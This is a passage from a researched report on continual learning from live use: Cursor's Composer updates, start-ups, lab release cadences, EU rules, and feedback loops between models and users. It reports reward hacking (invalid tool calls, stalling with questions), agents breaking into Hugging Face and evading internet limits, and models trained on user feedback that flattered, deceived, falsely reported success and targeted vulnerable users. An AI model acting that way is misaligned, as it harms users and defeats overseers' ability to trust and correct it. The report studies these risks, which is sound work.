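All three changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small. For example, if the percentages are relative and 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, 81.8% would stay afterwards. Like Tab's figures, these come from the vendor, and no outside group has confirmed them. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and do not report how many updates it took to produce these changes.

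Training Composer on how people use it is continual learning, since it makes lasting changes to the weights. But it would not teach Composer that one particular firm gives its customers 45 days to pay. Jackson and colleagues found the signal so noisy that they needed large batches to make progress, and a large batch averages one person's correction with everybody else's, so Composer improves for the typical programmer. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to what such a firm needs.

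Cursor's experience also does not show whether forgetting builds up over thousands of updates, because the company soon replaced Composer 1.5 with Composer 2, which it built from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with a trillion weights. A developer that regularly starts again from a new base model does not need to keep one model working well through years of updates.

### Two faults in the reward

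Live training gave Composer new opportunities for *reward hacking*, or scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, assuming there was nothing to learn from it. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

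In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Tab's reward has the same structure. Showing no suggestion earns zero, which is better than showing one that will probably be rejected. Cursor wants this behavior in autocomplete, but the same option lets an agent avoid work it was asked to do.

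Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be detected in live training than in simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users complain, and each complaint works as a bug report. This seems right for cheating that annoys users or changes a metric the company monitors, but live training would not expose a model that scored better by changing what its users were willing to accept.

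### What live training cannot do

Cursor uses live training to refine a model that is already good. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says simulated practice teaches the model to reason and call tools. If Cursor released a bad model, people would stop using it and Cursor would have no feedback to train on.

Simulations also give a clearer signal. A training program can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, which helps separate a good approach from a lucky one. A real user normally sees one attempt and has a bad experience if it goes badly, while a failed simulation wastes only some computer time. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, calls live training a "cherry on top".

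Live training is also expensive. In simulated training, the machines that write answers and those that update the weights can work at the same time if they use slightly stale data. Cassano says that Cursor keeps its live training fully on-policy, which leaves many chips idle while the company waits for users.

Moving the new weights is no longer much of an obstacle. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, but only some of them change at each step, so Fireworks and Cursor send only the differences, which might be a twentieth the size of the full model. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and each server stops for about 30 seconds to swap in the new version.

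The time users take to react sets a harder limit on how short the update cycle can be. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer jobs, someone might assign a task in the morning and check the result in the evening. That feedback would be more informative because it would cover finished work, but it would arrive after a five-hour cycle had ended. For this reason, Cassano expects to lengthen the interval again, though he is shortening it for now. Customers' demand for more capable agents could therefore lengthen the update cycle.

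### Start-ups that want to spread the method

Companies that build products on other firms' models have a financial reason to train their own. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, on a set of coding tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 in fast mode cost an average of $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cassano attributes Composer's low price to specialisation, since a model that only has to write software in Cursor can be smaller. Frequent updates did not produce that saving, but a company that has its own model can also update it.

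The start-up Trajectory helps companies outside programming do this. It launched in May 2026 with $15 million, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* reports a later investment that valued the 18-person company at $300 million.

Trajectory adapts an open model to each customer's work. When a customer-service agent made by Decagon, one of its customers, cannot solve a problem and hands the conversation to a person, Trajectory uses the failure to train the next version. Trajectory retrains models weekly, and MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* reports that the company aims to update them every hour or after every interaction.

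Such loops are harder to build outside programming. Al Jazeera's *ذكاء اصطناعي يتعلم من أخطائه يوميا* points out that a program usually either works or doesn't, while many other fields have no clear measure of success. Arjun Karanam, one of Trajectory's founders, thinks that even programmers' approval is a poor guide. In *Continual Learning*, a talk at an event held by Sequoia Capital, which later led a funding round for Trajectory, he says that people accept almost everything a coding agent does and find out five changes later that something broke. He would rather have models learn from edits, undos and repeated attempts.

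Karanam also wants only some lessons stored in the weights. If a tool call keeps failing for everyone, the model should learn to use the tool properly. If a company has left the stock exchange, or one user dislikes a feature, the system should store that as text. He expects some lessons to belong in a separate model for each organisation. Under his scheme, "net-45" would probably go into a note or the model for the clerk's firm, and would stay out of any model shared with other firms.

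Two Stanford professors founded Noeri, which has raised $110 million for a similar idea. Its system analyzes a company's work and proposes changes to instructions, tools and the choice of model. It also proposes changes to the weights "where it pays off". A person approves every change.

Core Automation, which former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded in 2026, has more radical plans. It aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and new designs that scale better than the Transformer. It intends to automate its own research first, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Sacra's *Core Automation* lists a first investment of $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. In August 2026, Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing in which the company sought up to $500 million more. The company had no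 commercial product as of May, according to Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk*. Its fundraising therefore reflects investors' hopes and is little evidence of how often developers update their models today.

Trajectory's two rounds, Noeri's funding and Core Automation's first investment total $270 million, about 3% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. If one of these companies finds a method that works, the large laboratories could afford to copy it quickly.

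### Release dates at the large laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced that they update a general assistant's weights from live use nearly as often as Cursor does. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers released new models only as named versions every few months. To adapt assistants to individual users, the laboratories still rely on stored notes, as Hornstein describes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. A laboratory could be training on live use without announcing it, but a company with a successful method would have some reason to advertise it, as Cursor did.

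Named releases have become more frequent. Anthropic took over 14 months to go from Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024, to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It then released Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by late September 2026, an average of one every ten weeks. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. It then released seven more numbered versions by early September 2026, about one every eight weeks, ending with GPT-6 Astra.

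These comparisons exaggerate the change. Anthropic released three versions of its mid-sized Sonnet model during the long gap between Opus models, so its average interval between releases was already under four months. OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Companies can also give a new number to a minor improvement.

More frequent releases do not show that a laboratory is training on deployment data. Olmo 3.1, for instance, needed no new data from users. The interval between releases can also be shorter than the delay between a user's correction and a model that reflects it, because a laboratory can overlap its projects. If each version takes six months and three teams start two months apart, customers get a new model every two months, but a conversation that misses the start of one project may take more than six months to influence a release.

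A single version name can also cover several updates, as it did with Composer 1.5. A developer's own account of what data went into each version, and when people produced that data, would be better evidence.

### Tests and approvals for each version

Every new version needs some testing. Cursor's automated checks fit inside a five-hour cycle, but a human red team cannot work that fast. If a thorough review takes two weeks, a company doing one at a time can complete at most 26 a year. A five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 versions in that time, so most would be released with only the automated checks. The company would have to review a sample of versions or limit how much the model could change between reviews.

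Customers may want their own checks as well. AI Engineer's *Trajectory* describes a process in which customers choose what data enters training, and each update must pass their tests and get their approval before release. This safeguard is sensible but conflicts with the company's goal of hourly updates. If each approval took a person half an hour, a hundred customers with hourly updates would need 50 people reviewing at any one time.

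The large laboratories' safety frameworks mostly concern larger jumps in ability. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered every new frontier model, but covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. At Composer's fastest pace, a developer could release about 870 versions in the six months between assessments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Rules like these slow major releases, but they did little to prevent many small updates.

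### Data that customers will not share

An AI office assistant would learn most from documents that firms are least willing to share. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and many companies that build on their models make similar promises to their own clients. Cursor's method is therefore hard to apply in law or accounting, where a contract may contain another party's confidential information.

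Karanam proposes measuring general patterns in a customer's data, generating artificial examples with the same patterns, and training on those. He gives no results showing how much useful information survives. The method should work best for common situations. An unusual payment term that only one client uses is harder to handle. If the artificial data omits the term, the model learns nothing about it, but including it may reveal what the client wanted to keep private.

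A separate model for each customer avoids mixing different firms' data, but it is more expensive to serve, even with low-rank adapters. Baseten, which hosts models and serves adapters for Trajectory, describes systems that have to manage thousands of slightly different variants. Each variant needs its own access controls, monitoring and version history. Baseten sells this service, so it has an interest in emphasising the difficulty, but the work grows with every customer and every update. Composer avoids most of this work because all its users share the same weights.

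### European law and the 2026 pauses

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of *high-risk* systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". High-risk systems include software for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness.

A hiring tool, for example, might learn from which applicants recruiters interview. Recruiters would mostly interview people the tool had ranked highly, so training on their choices would reinforce its earlier rankings even if they were wrong. The developer would have to guard against this feedback loop.

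Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system. It makes an exception for learning systems if the developer specified the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act therefore allows frequent updates within limits that the developer has planned. A model that learned whatever its users taught it would be much harder to keep within those limits.

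These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding and invoicing assistants would normally fall outside the high-risk category. The Act has therefore probably done little so far to slow the companies that update most often.

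Safety incidents had a more immediate effect on the large laboratories. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. In September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused further training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

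Two weeks is a modest delay for a model that gets a new version every two months, but Composer would miss about 67 updates in that time. The incidents arose in training and testing, not from learning on customers' work. But any developer that trained a powerful agent on live work would have to contain it while its weights were changing and it had access to real systems.

### Where the cycle has become shorter

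| Model | Typical time between versions | Evidence that it learns from live use |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours (September 2025) | Detailed account from the company |
| Cursor Composer | As little as 5 hours (March 2026) | Detailed account from the company |
| Trajectory's customer models | About a week | Company statements, few results |
| OpenAI's numbered GPT models | About 8 weeks | No comparable public account |
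| Anthropic's Opus models | About 10 weeks | No comparable public account |

The cycle has shortened from months to hours only for specialised coding models. Cursor can update this often because it controls the editor, serves one set of weights to a huge number of users, and gets fairly clear feedback from them within an hour. An accounting assistant would have fewer users, slower feedback and stricter contracts, so a weekly update for each firm seems more realistic than an hourly update for everyone.

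Commercial competition has probably made batched retraining of general assistants more frequent, but there is no good public evidence that developers have replaced it. The pressure could grow if a company like Trajectory showed that, on ordinary office work, weekly training beat giving the latest general model good notes. Customers would then have a reason to ask the large laboratories for weekly training, and perhaps to let the laboratories use more customer data.

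## How infrequent batched retraining limits self-induced shift

Self-induced distribution shift occurs when a model influences people and so changes the data used to train its next version. Infrequent batched retraining slows this loop. A laboratory that moved from a new version every two months to one every day would train far more often on data from people its own model had just influenced. Infrequent retraining also usually prevents training from rewarding a model for its influence on people, though developers did not adopt it for that purpose.

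### Drift and incentive

The loop by itself produces *drift*, because a model's outputs change its users and the next model learns from the changed users. This happens even if nothing in training favours the change. An *incentive* is a different danger, which exists when a model could score better by changing its users, for instance by deterring customers whose invoices are hard to predict.

Researchers who study *performative prediction*, meaning predictions that alter what they predict, have a formula that helps to separate the two. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a candidate to replace it, and *D*(θ) the data that people produce once θ is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the candidate's error after release as follows:

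Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The part before the bracket is the candidate's error on today's users, and reducing it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in error caused by changing the users, and making it negative is *steering*. Suppose a candidate's predictions of payment terms are off by an average of five days for today's customers. After release, it nudges many of them toward net-45, and its average error falls to three days. The two-day drop is all steering, because the model would still be off by five days for the customers as they were before release.

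Ordinary training on collected data reduces only the error on today's users, since no change to the weights can alter invoices that firms have already sent. The model still has the opportunity to steer its future data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learner would not pursue it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* if it would. Even hiding the incentive completely does not rule out drift because, as they point out, the behaviour may still occur by accident.

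### Drift without a reward

Suppose firms left to themselves would give customers 20 days to pay, and each day in the assistant's suggestion adds half a day to the terms they actually give. The developer trains the original assistant on untouched invoices, so it suggests 20 days. Firms then give 30. The next version learns to match them and suggests 30, and firms give 35. Later versions suggest 35, 37.5 and 38.75 days, approaching

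μ / (1 − ε) = 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40

where μ is the number of days firms would choose alone and ε is the strength of the model's pull. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, use the same formula in a simulation. If ε were 1 or more, the suggestions would keep rising.

At 40 days the assistant's suggestions match what firms do, so retraining no longer changes them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a *stable point* to an echo chamber, because the data that result from the model never contradict it. A developer who checked only accuracy would see the model improve with every release and might not notice that firms now waited twice as long to be paid.

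After five retrainings, the suggestion is within a day of 40. With a release every two months, this takes ten months, which gives people some time to notice. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, it could take about a day, but only if firms changed their terms within hours. If firms took weeks, that delay would limit the drift, and retraining more often would speed it up very little.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared releasing a new version after every example with collecting many examples between releases. They proved that both schedules reach the stable point if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. In their simulations, frequent releases reached it faster when the effect was weak, while delayed releases did better when it was strong. They found the same pattern with a simulated bank that scored loan applicants, who then altered their applications to get better scores.

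The comparison measures how efficiently a developer reaches the stable point, so it isn't evidence that delay is safer when a model has a lot of influence. In the invoice example, reaching that point sooner means changing the customers sooner.

### What delay, batching and shuffling do

Whether training reveals an incentive depends on which of an output's later effects count toward its score. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* as the span of time over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. If training ran from January to July, this span could not exceed six months, because no update could depend on anything later. The span can also be much shorter, covering only one invoice if a developer scores each draft invoice by itself.

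Long delays between retraining runs tend to limit a model's incentive to change customers' behavior, because its answers are rarely rewarded for their later effects. By the time customers have adopted net-45 payment terms, the developer has usually finished scoring the answers that suggested them. The more predictable invoices that result benefit a later version of the model, which is trained on them as a fact about the world. The developer could undo this protection by keeping records that linked each answer to what the customer did a year later, and then rewarding the answers accordingly.

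Batched retraining keeps the data fixed while the weights change. Thousands of training steps may pass before anyone uses the updated model, so no step can benefit from users' reactions to the previous one.

Shuffling the training examples breaks most of the links a learner could form between consecutive examples. In the original order, Monday's suggestion of net-45 might come just before Tuesday's easily predicted invoice, and a learner that carries something over from one example to the next could link them. Shuffling doesn't affect credit within a single example, such as one score for a whole month of an agent's work.

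Developers had other reasons for all three practices, such as preventing forgetting and leaving time for tests. *Alchemist* (2025) proposes a system for faster updates and treats the wait for new data as a problem to solve. Krueger and colleagues call offline training a common but "potentially brittle" way to hide these incentives. Someone who does not know what is hiding an incentive can reveal it with a change that looks harmless.

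### A game against one's own past

To find out which changes do this, Krueger and colleagues built a tiny game based on the prisoner's dilemma. At each step, a learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent is its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, cooperating now earns 1/2 less than defecting. Whatever it does now, having cooperated last time earns 1 more. With credit over one step, cooperating is therefore worth −1/2 and the learner should defect. With credit over two steps, it is worth −1/2 + 1 = 1/2 and the learner should cooperate. More generally, if training multiplies the next step's reward by a discount γ, cooperating is worth

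−1/2 + γ

and pays off whenever γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to zero, so that training officially ignored the future.

Cooperation counts as failure in this game because it represents giving a worse answer today to have an easier user tomorrow, which a developer who scores answers one at a time does not want. The learner cannot see its previous choice, and its strategy is a single adjustable number, the probability that it defects.

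In a companion test, the learner predicts two random quantities, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other quantity's variance, σ², from the error at the next step. It therefore reduces the total error over two steps if σ² is large enough, but always increases the error over one step.

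### Which learners took the bait

Plain learners passed both tests. They updated constantly, and each action or prediction affected what came next, but they almost never gave up a present reward for a future one.

Adding an outer loop called *population-based training* changed the results. This loop runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a set interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then slightly changes every learner's learning rate. The score was only the reward at the last step of the interval. No learner's objective included future rewards, yet large populations often learned to cooperate.

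This became more common with shorter intervals between selections, because the outer loop had more chances to act. It also became more common with larger populations, of up to 1,000 learners, because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for selection to copy.

Selection favoured cooperation even when it took place after every step and each score covered only one reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection copies it over a second learner. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected the step before. It now ranks last, so selection replaces it with the copy, which also defects. By the payoffs in the table, both defectors then earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators, and selection favours the cooperators.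 Each learner's reward depends partly on its own earlier choices, so even a single reward contains information about the past.

The researchers tested two suspected causes. To isolate the effect of long-horizon credit, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that scored learners on the sum of their last *T* rewards. Learners then cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1.

To isolate correlation, they used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In three of the five runs they show in detail, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, 10 ended up mostly cooperating, and cooperation persisted in much longer runs. The learner needed a favourable start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first step that followed cooperation. Without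 these, it always learned to defect.

Q-learning can go wrong here because a learner that cooperates now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its estimate for cooperating includes rewards that its earlier cooperation produced. Its estimate for defecting also includes the penalties for earlier defections.

Retraining on old logs could have the same fault. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of records from two versions of a model, one that cooperates 95% of the time and one that defects 95% of the time. Within each version's records, defecting earns 1/2 more on average. In the pool, cooperating earns about −0.1 and defecting about −0.4, so cooperating looks better. Shuffling the records does not change these averages. Records from a single frozen version would have correctly shown that defecting earns more. Batching protects against this error only if the developer keeps the versions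 apart or accounts for which one produced each record.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then takes the loss itself, while the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns before selection to an environment it has influenced.

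Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of plain learners in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In every Q-learning run, swapping kept the agents from cooperating most of the time.

The next experiment was less artificial and simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article a reader will click and puts one type at the top. Seeing that type always raises the reader type's interest in similar articles. Readers who like the top article also become more likely to return, which gradually changes who uses the site.

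Drift was built into this simulation, so recommenders changed their readers even without selection. Within a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the site. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy made them more accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, because more accurate recommenders might have more influence regardless of selection. Recommenders that had gone through selection caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Selection seems to have led to exploitation of readers only once the recommenders were fairly accurate, which suggests that a test on weak models could miss the problem. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, including a readership that changed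 faster than individual readers' interests.

On the news site, context swapping did not significantly change the speed or size of the shift when selection was in place, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site had developed different readerships, so a recommender that suited one could be wrong for the next. Real customers differ at least as much. Moving an assistant between an accounting firm and a hospital would reduce its reward for influencing either, but it would also lose some of what it had usefully learned about each.

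### Choosing checkpoints by live tests

The plain learners updated constantly and still passed, so frequent updates alone did not reveal the incentive. Long-horizon credit, selection among learners, and correlation between a learner's past and present behaviour did reveal it. For a commercial model, how versions are scored and selected therefore matters more than how many updates it receives per day.

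Rewarding a model for long-term outcomes is the clearest case in which infrequent retraining does not remove the incentive to change users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. A developer that rewarded an assistant when customers renewed a year later would create this incentive even if it retrained only once a year.

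Krueger and colleagues did not study a commercial product, so applying their work to selection among checkpoints requires an inference. A developer could train several checkpoints, give each to a different group of users in an A/B test, and release the one whose users are happiest. This resembles population-based training. If each group stays with one checkpoint throughout, that checkpoint benefits from any change it causes in its own users.

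The length of the test then matters. Suppose each day of the test counts as one step of the game, and two groups of users have so far had a model that defects. A checkpoint that keeps defecting earns −1/2 every day, while one that cooperates earns −1 on the first day and 0 afterwards. The defector has the higher total after one day, the two are equal after two days, and the cooperator leads after a week, with −1 against −3.5. A week-long test can therefore select for influence over users that a one-day test would miss, even though the weekly schedule is slower.

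Several differences make the product case milder. Krueger and colleagues found the most cooperation in large populations, while a developer might compare only two or three checkpoints. Selection can favor influence over users only if at least one checkpoint already influences its users in a way that improves its score. When the developer releases the winner to everyone, all the next candidates start with the same users, so none gains an advantage over the others from its predecessor's influence. Cursor's five-hour loop mostly uses automated tests to reject versions that have become worse, which is weaker selection than keeping the version users like best.

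But even weak selection could add up over hundreds of releases. A discussion published by Redwood Research describes what it calls the *alignment drift hypothesis*, which holds that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers choose each one using fixed but unreliable measures of alignment. The writer does not think this always happens. It is most plausible when every test misses the same problem. If every release had to keep users satisfied and no test measured how the assistant had changed those users, checkpoints that raised satisfaction slightly by influencing users would keep passing.

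### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have published a run of the 2020 game on a language model. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by one of the game's creators, suggests the idea but reports no results. The game tests learning methods, so a language model that is already trained first has to learn what its goal is. If the goal is explained in a prompt, the result may depend heavily on the wording. Fine-tuning the model inside the game with one-step rewards would be a cleaner test, and the post describes cooperation there as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

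Even that result could be ambiguous. A model might cooperate because it imitates the many far-sighted people in its training data, as a reader of the post pointed out. It might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or hostility to humanity, then trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs. In most experiments, each generation started again from the original model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. The traits usually persisted or faded, and a trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs in which the models wrote free-form documents. When a trait did grow in these runs, the text usually deteriorated, sometimes into rows of emojis.

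The exception was preference training that built on the latest checkpoint. At each cycle, the researchers trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to those of the original model. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew stronger over successive cycles, in some runs to an extreme. The models remained fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. When the researchers restarted from the original model at each cycle, these traits mostly did not grow. They grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and stopped growing after the second cycle.

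Both versions trained in batches, so the growth came from starting each batch with the model produced by the last. A trait could still accumulate in models released only twice a year if each continued from the previous one, but might not if training restarted from an older checkpoint every week. Restarting doesn't fully prevent accumulation, because the new data can still come from people influenced by earlier versions.

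The experiment had no users and instead assumed that people always preferred the newer model's answers, a fairly extreme version of what might happen when a developer trains on feedback. The datasets were small, and the researchers used only 12 questions to measure each trait. The result concerns drift. The researchers did not test whether a model would accept a worse score now to change its users later, so that question, raised in 2020, remains open.

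### Slow loops and fast corrections

A model can influence its successor even when releases are months apart, because people publish text written with language models and developers collect it for the next round of pretraining. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies how successive generations of models trained on such text can shift and misrepresent what people originally wrote. This loop can affect a laboratory that has never trained on user conversations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review results suggesting that the loop stabilizes if model-written text remains a small enough share of the data.

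A frozen model also keeps changing its users between releases. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a user and a model as one system, in which the model's replies affect what the person asks next and which tasks they attempt in later conversations. Some laboratories test a new model by replaying recent conversations with it, but the user's messages stay the same. This measures the new model on *D*(φ), the users whom the old model shaped. It cannot show how people would respond to the new model, however long the laboratory waits to release it.

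Waiting to retrain also has drawbacks, because users change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines real requests and finds that they change considerably over time, which affects models trained on earlier ones. *Alchemist* gives new programming styles and outdated regulations as examples. If a new law banned a payment term, an assistant that learned of the change six months late could keep putting the term on invoices until then.

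Slow, complete retraining can make a feedback loop less stable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a traffic forecast, where predicting a long trip keeps drivers away, which shortens the trip. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes when the forecast is 30, and each minute added to the forecast cuts the real time by 0.9 minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes then produces a trip of 21. A model retrained on those trips forecasts 21, which attracts drivers and produces a trip of about 38. The forecasts keep alternating above and below 30, and after ten retrainings they are still off by about 3.5 minutes.

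If the developer instead updated the forecast daily, moving it a tenth of the way toward that day's result, the forecast would fall steadily toward 30 and be about 1.2 minutes off after ten days. At one release every two months, the ten complete retrainings would take 20 months.

Frequent updates work well here because every wrong forecast produces a visible error that shows which way to correct it. In the invoice example, by contrast, firms move toward whatever the assistant suggests, so the error shrinks even as their payment terms double. Faster updates would correct a sudden mistake, such as a misread regulation, but they would also bring the assistant to 40-day terms more quickly, and the developer would see nothing in its accuracy that signaled a reason to stop.

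## What training on user feedback has done, and what could replace the delay

The 2020 experiments on hidden incentives used very small learners in artificial games. Since 2024, researchers and companies have trained language models on real and simulated user approval. The resulting models flattered people, lied to them and exploited quirks in how people give ratings. It is less clear whether any of them changed what their users wanted, because these projects did not measure that.

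### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and used the updated model for the next round. The method needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, which chat products collect for free.

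The researchers built four settings in which users would reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
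| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Every simulated user in these first runs rewarded it, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a population in which only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent enough to reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their profiles, encouraged their harmful wishes, and gave nearly everyone else normal advice.

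Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate.

Mixing safety examples into training did little to stop the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that they had solved the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed most of the harm. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no worse than the original's.

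Filtering the training data worked better. A second model removed conversations it judged harmful before the first model could train on them, which often reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. Such discouragement is harder to detect than a false confirmation. None of the four versions of the filter was best in every setting.

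The therapy and political results show flattery, and the booking result shows reward hacking. The advice setting comes closest to a real change in users, because the model raised its later ratings by influencing what the simulated users did. But the researchers had written that response into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic. The simulated users also did not carry their experiences into later conversations. The result shows that training can produce this kind of influence when it raises ratings, but not how often it would raise ratings with real people.

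El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales, votes and engagement rose, along with deception and disinformation. This is also evidence of reward hacking, but it is again uncertain how real audiences would respond.

### Real reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used reactions from people who talked to the Meta AI chatbot. Users can add a heart to a reply, and do so about once in every 1,000 messages. The team trained a small model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen groups of users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

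| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The larger increase is much larger than chance would likely produce.

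People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot with the larger reward therefore started saying goodbye to people who had not finished, sometimes at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The goodbyes are clear reward hacking, while the more cheerful tone the team noticed is closer to flattery. Similar groups of people were reacting to different replies, so the extra hearts are not evidence that users had changed.

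*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

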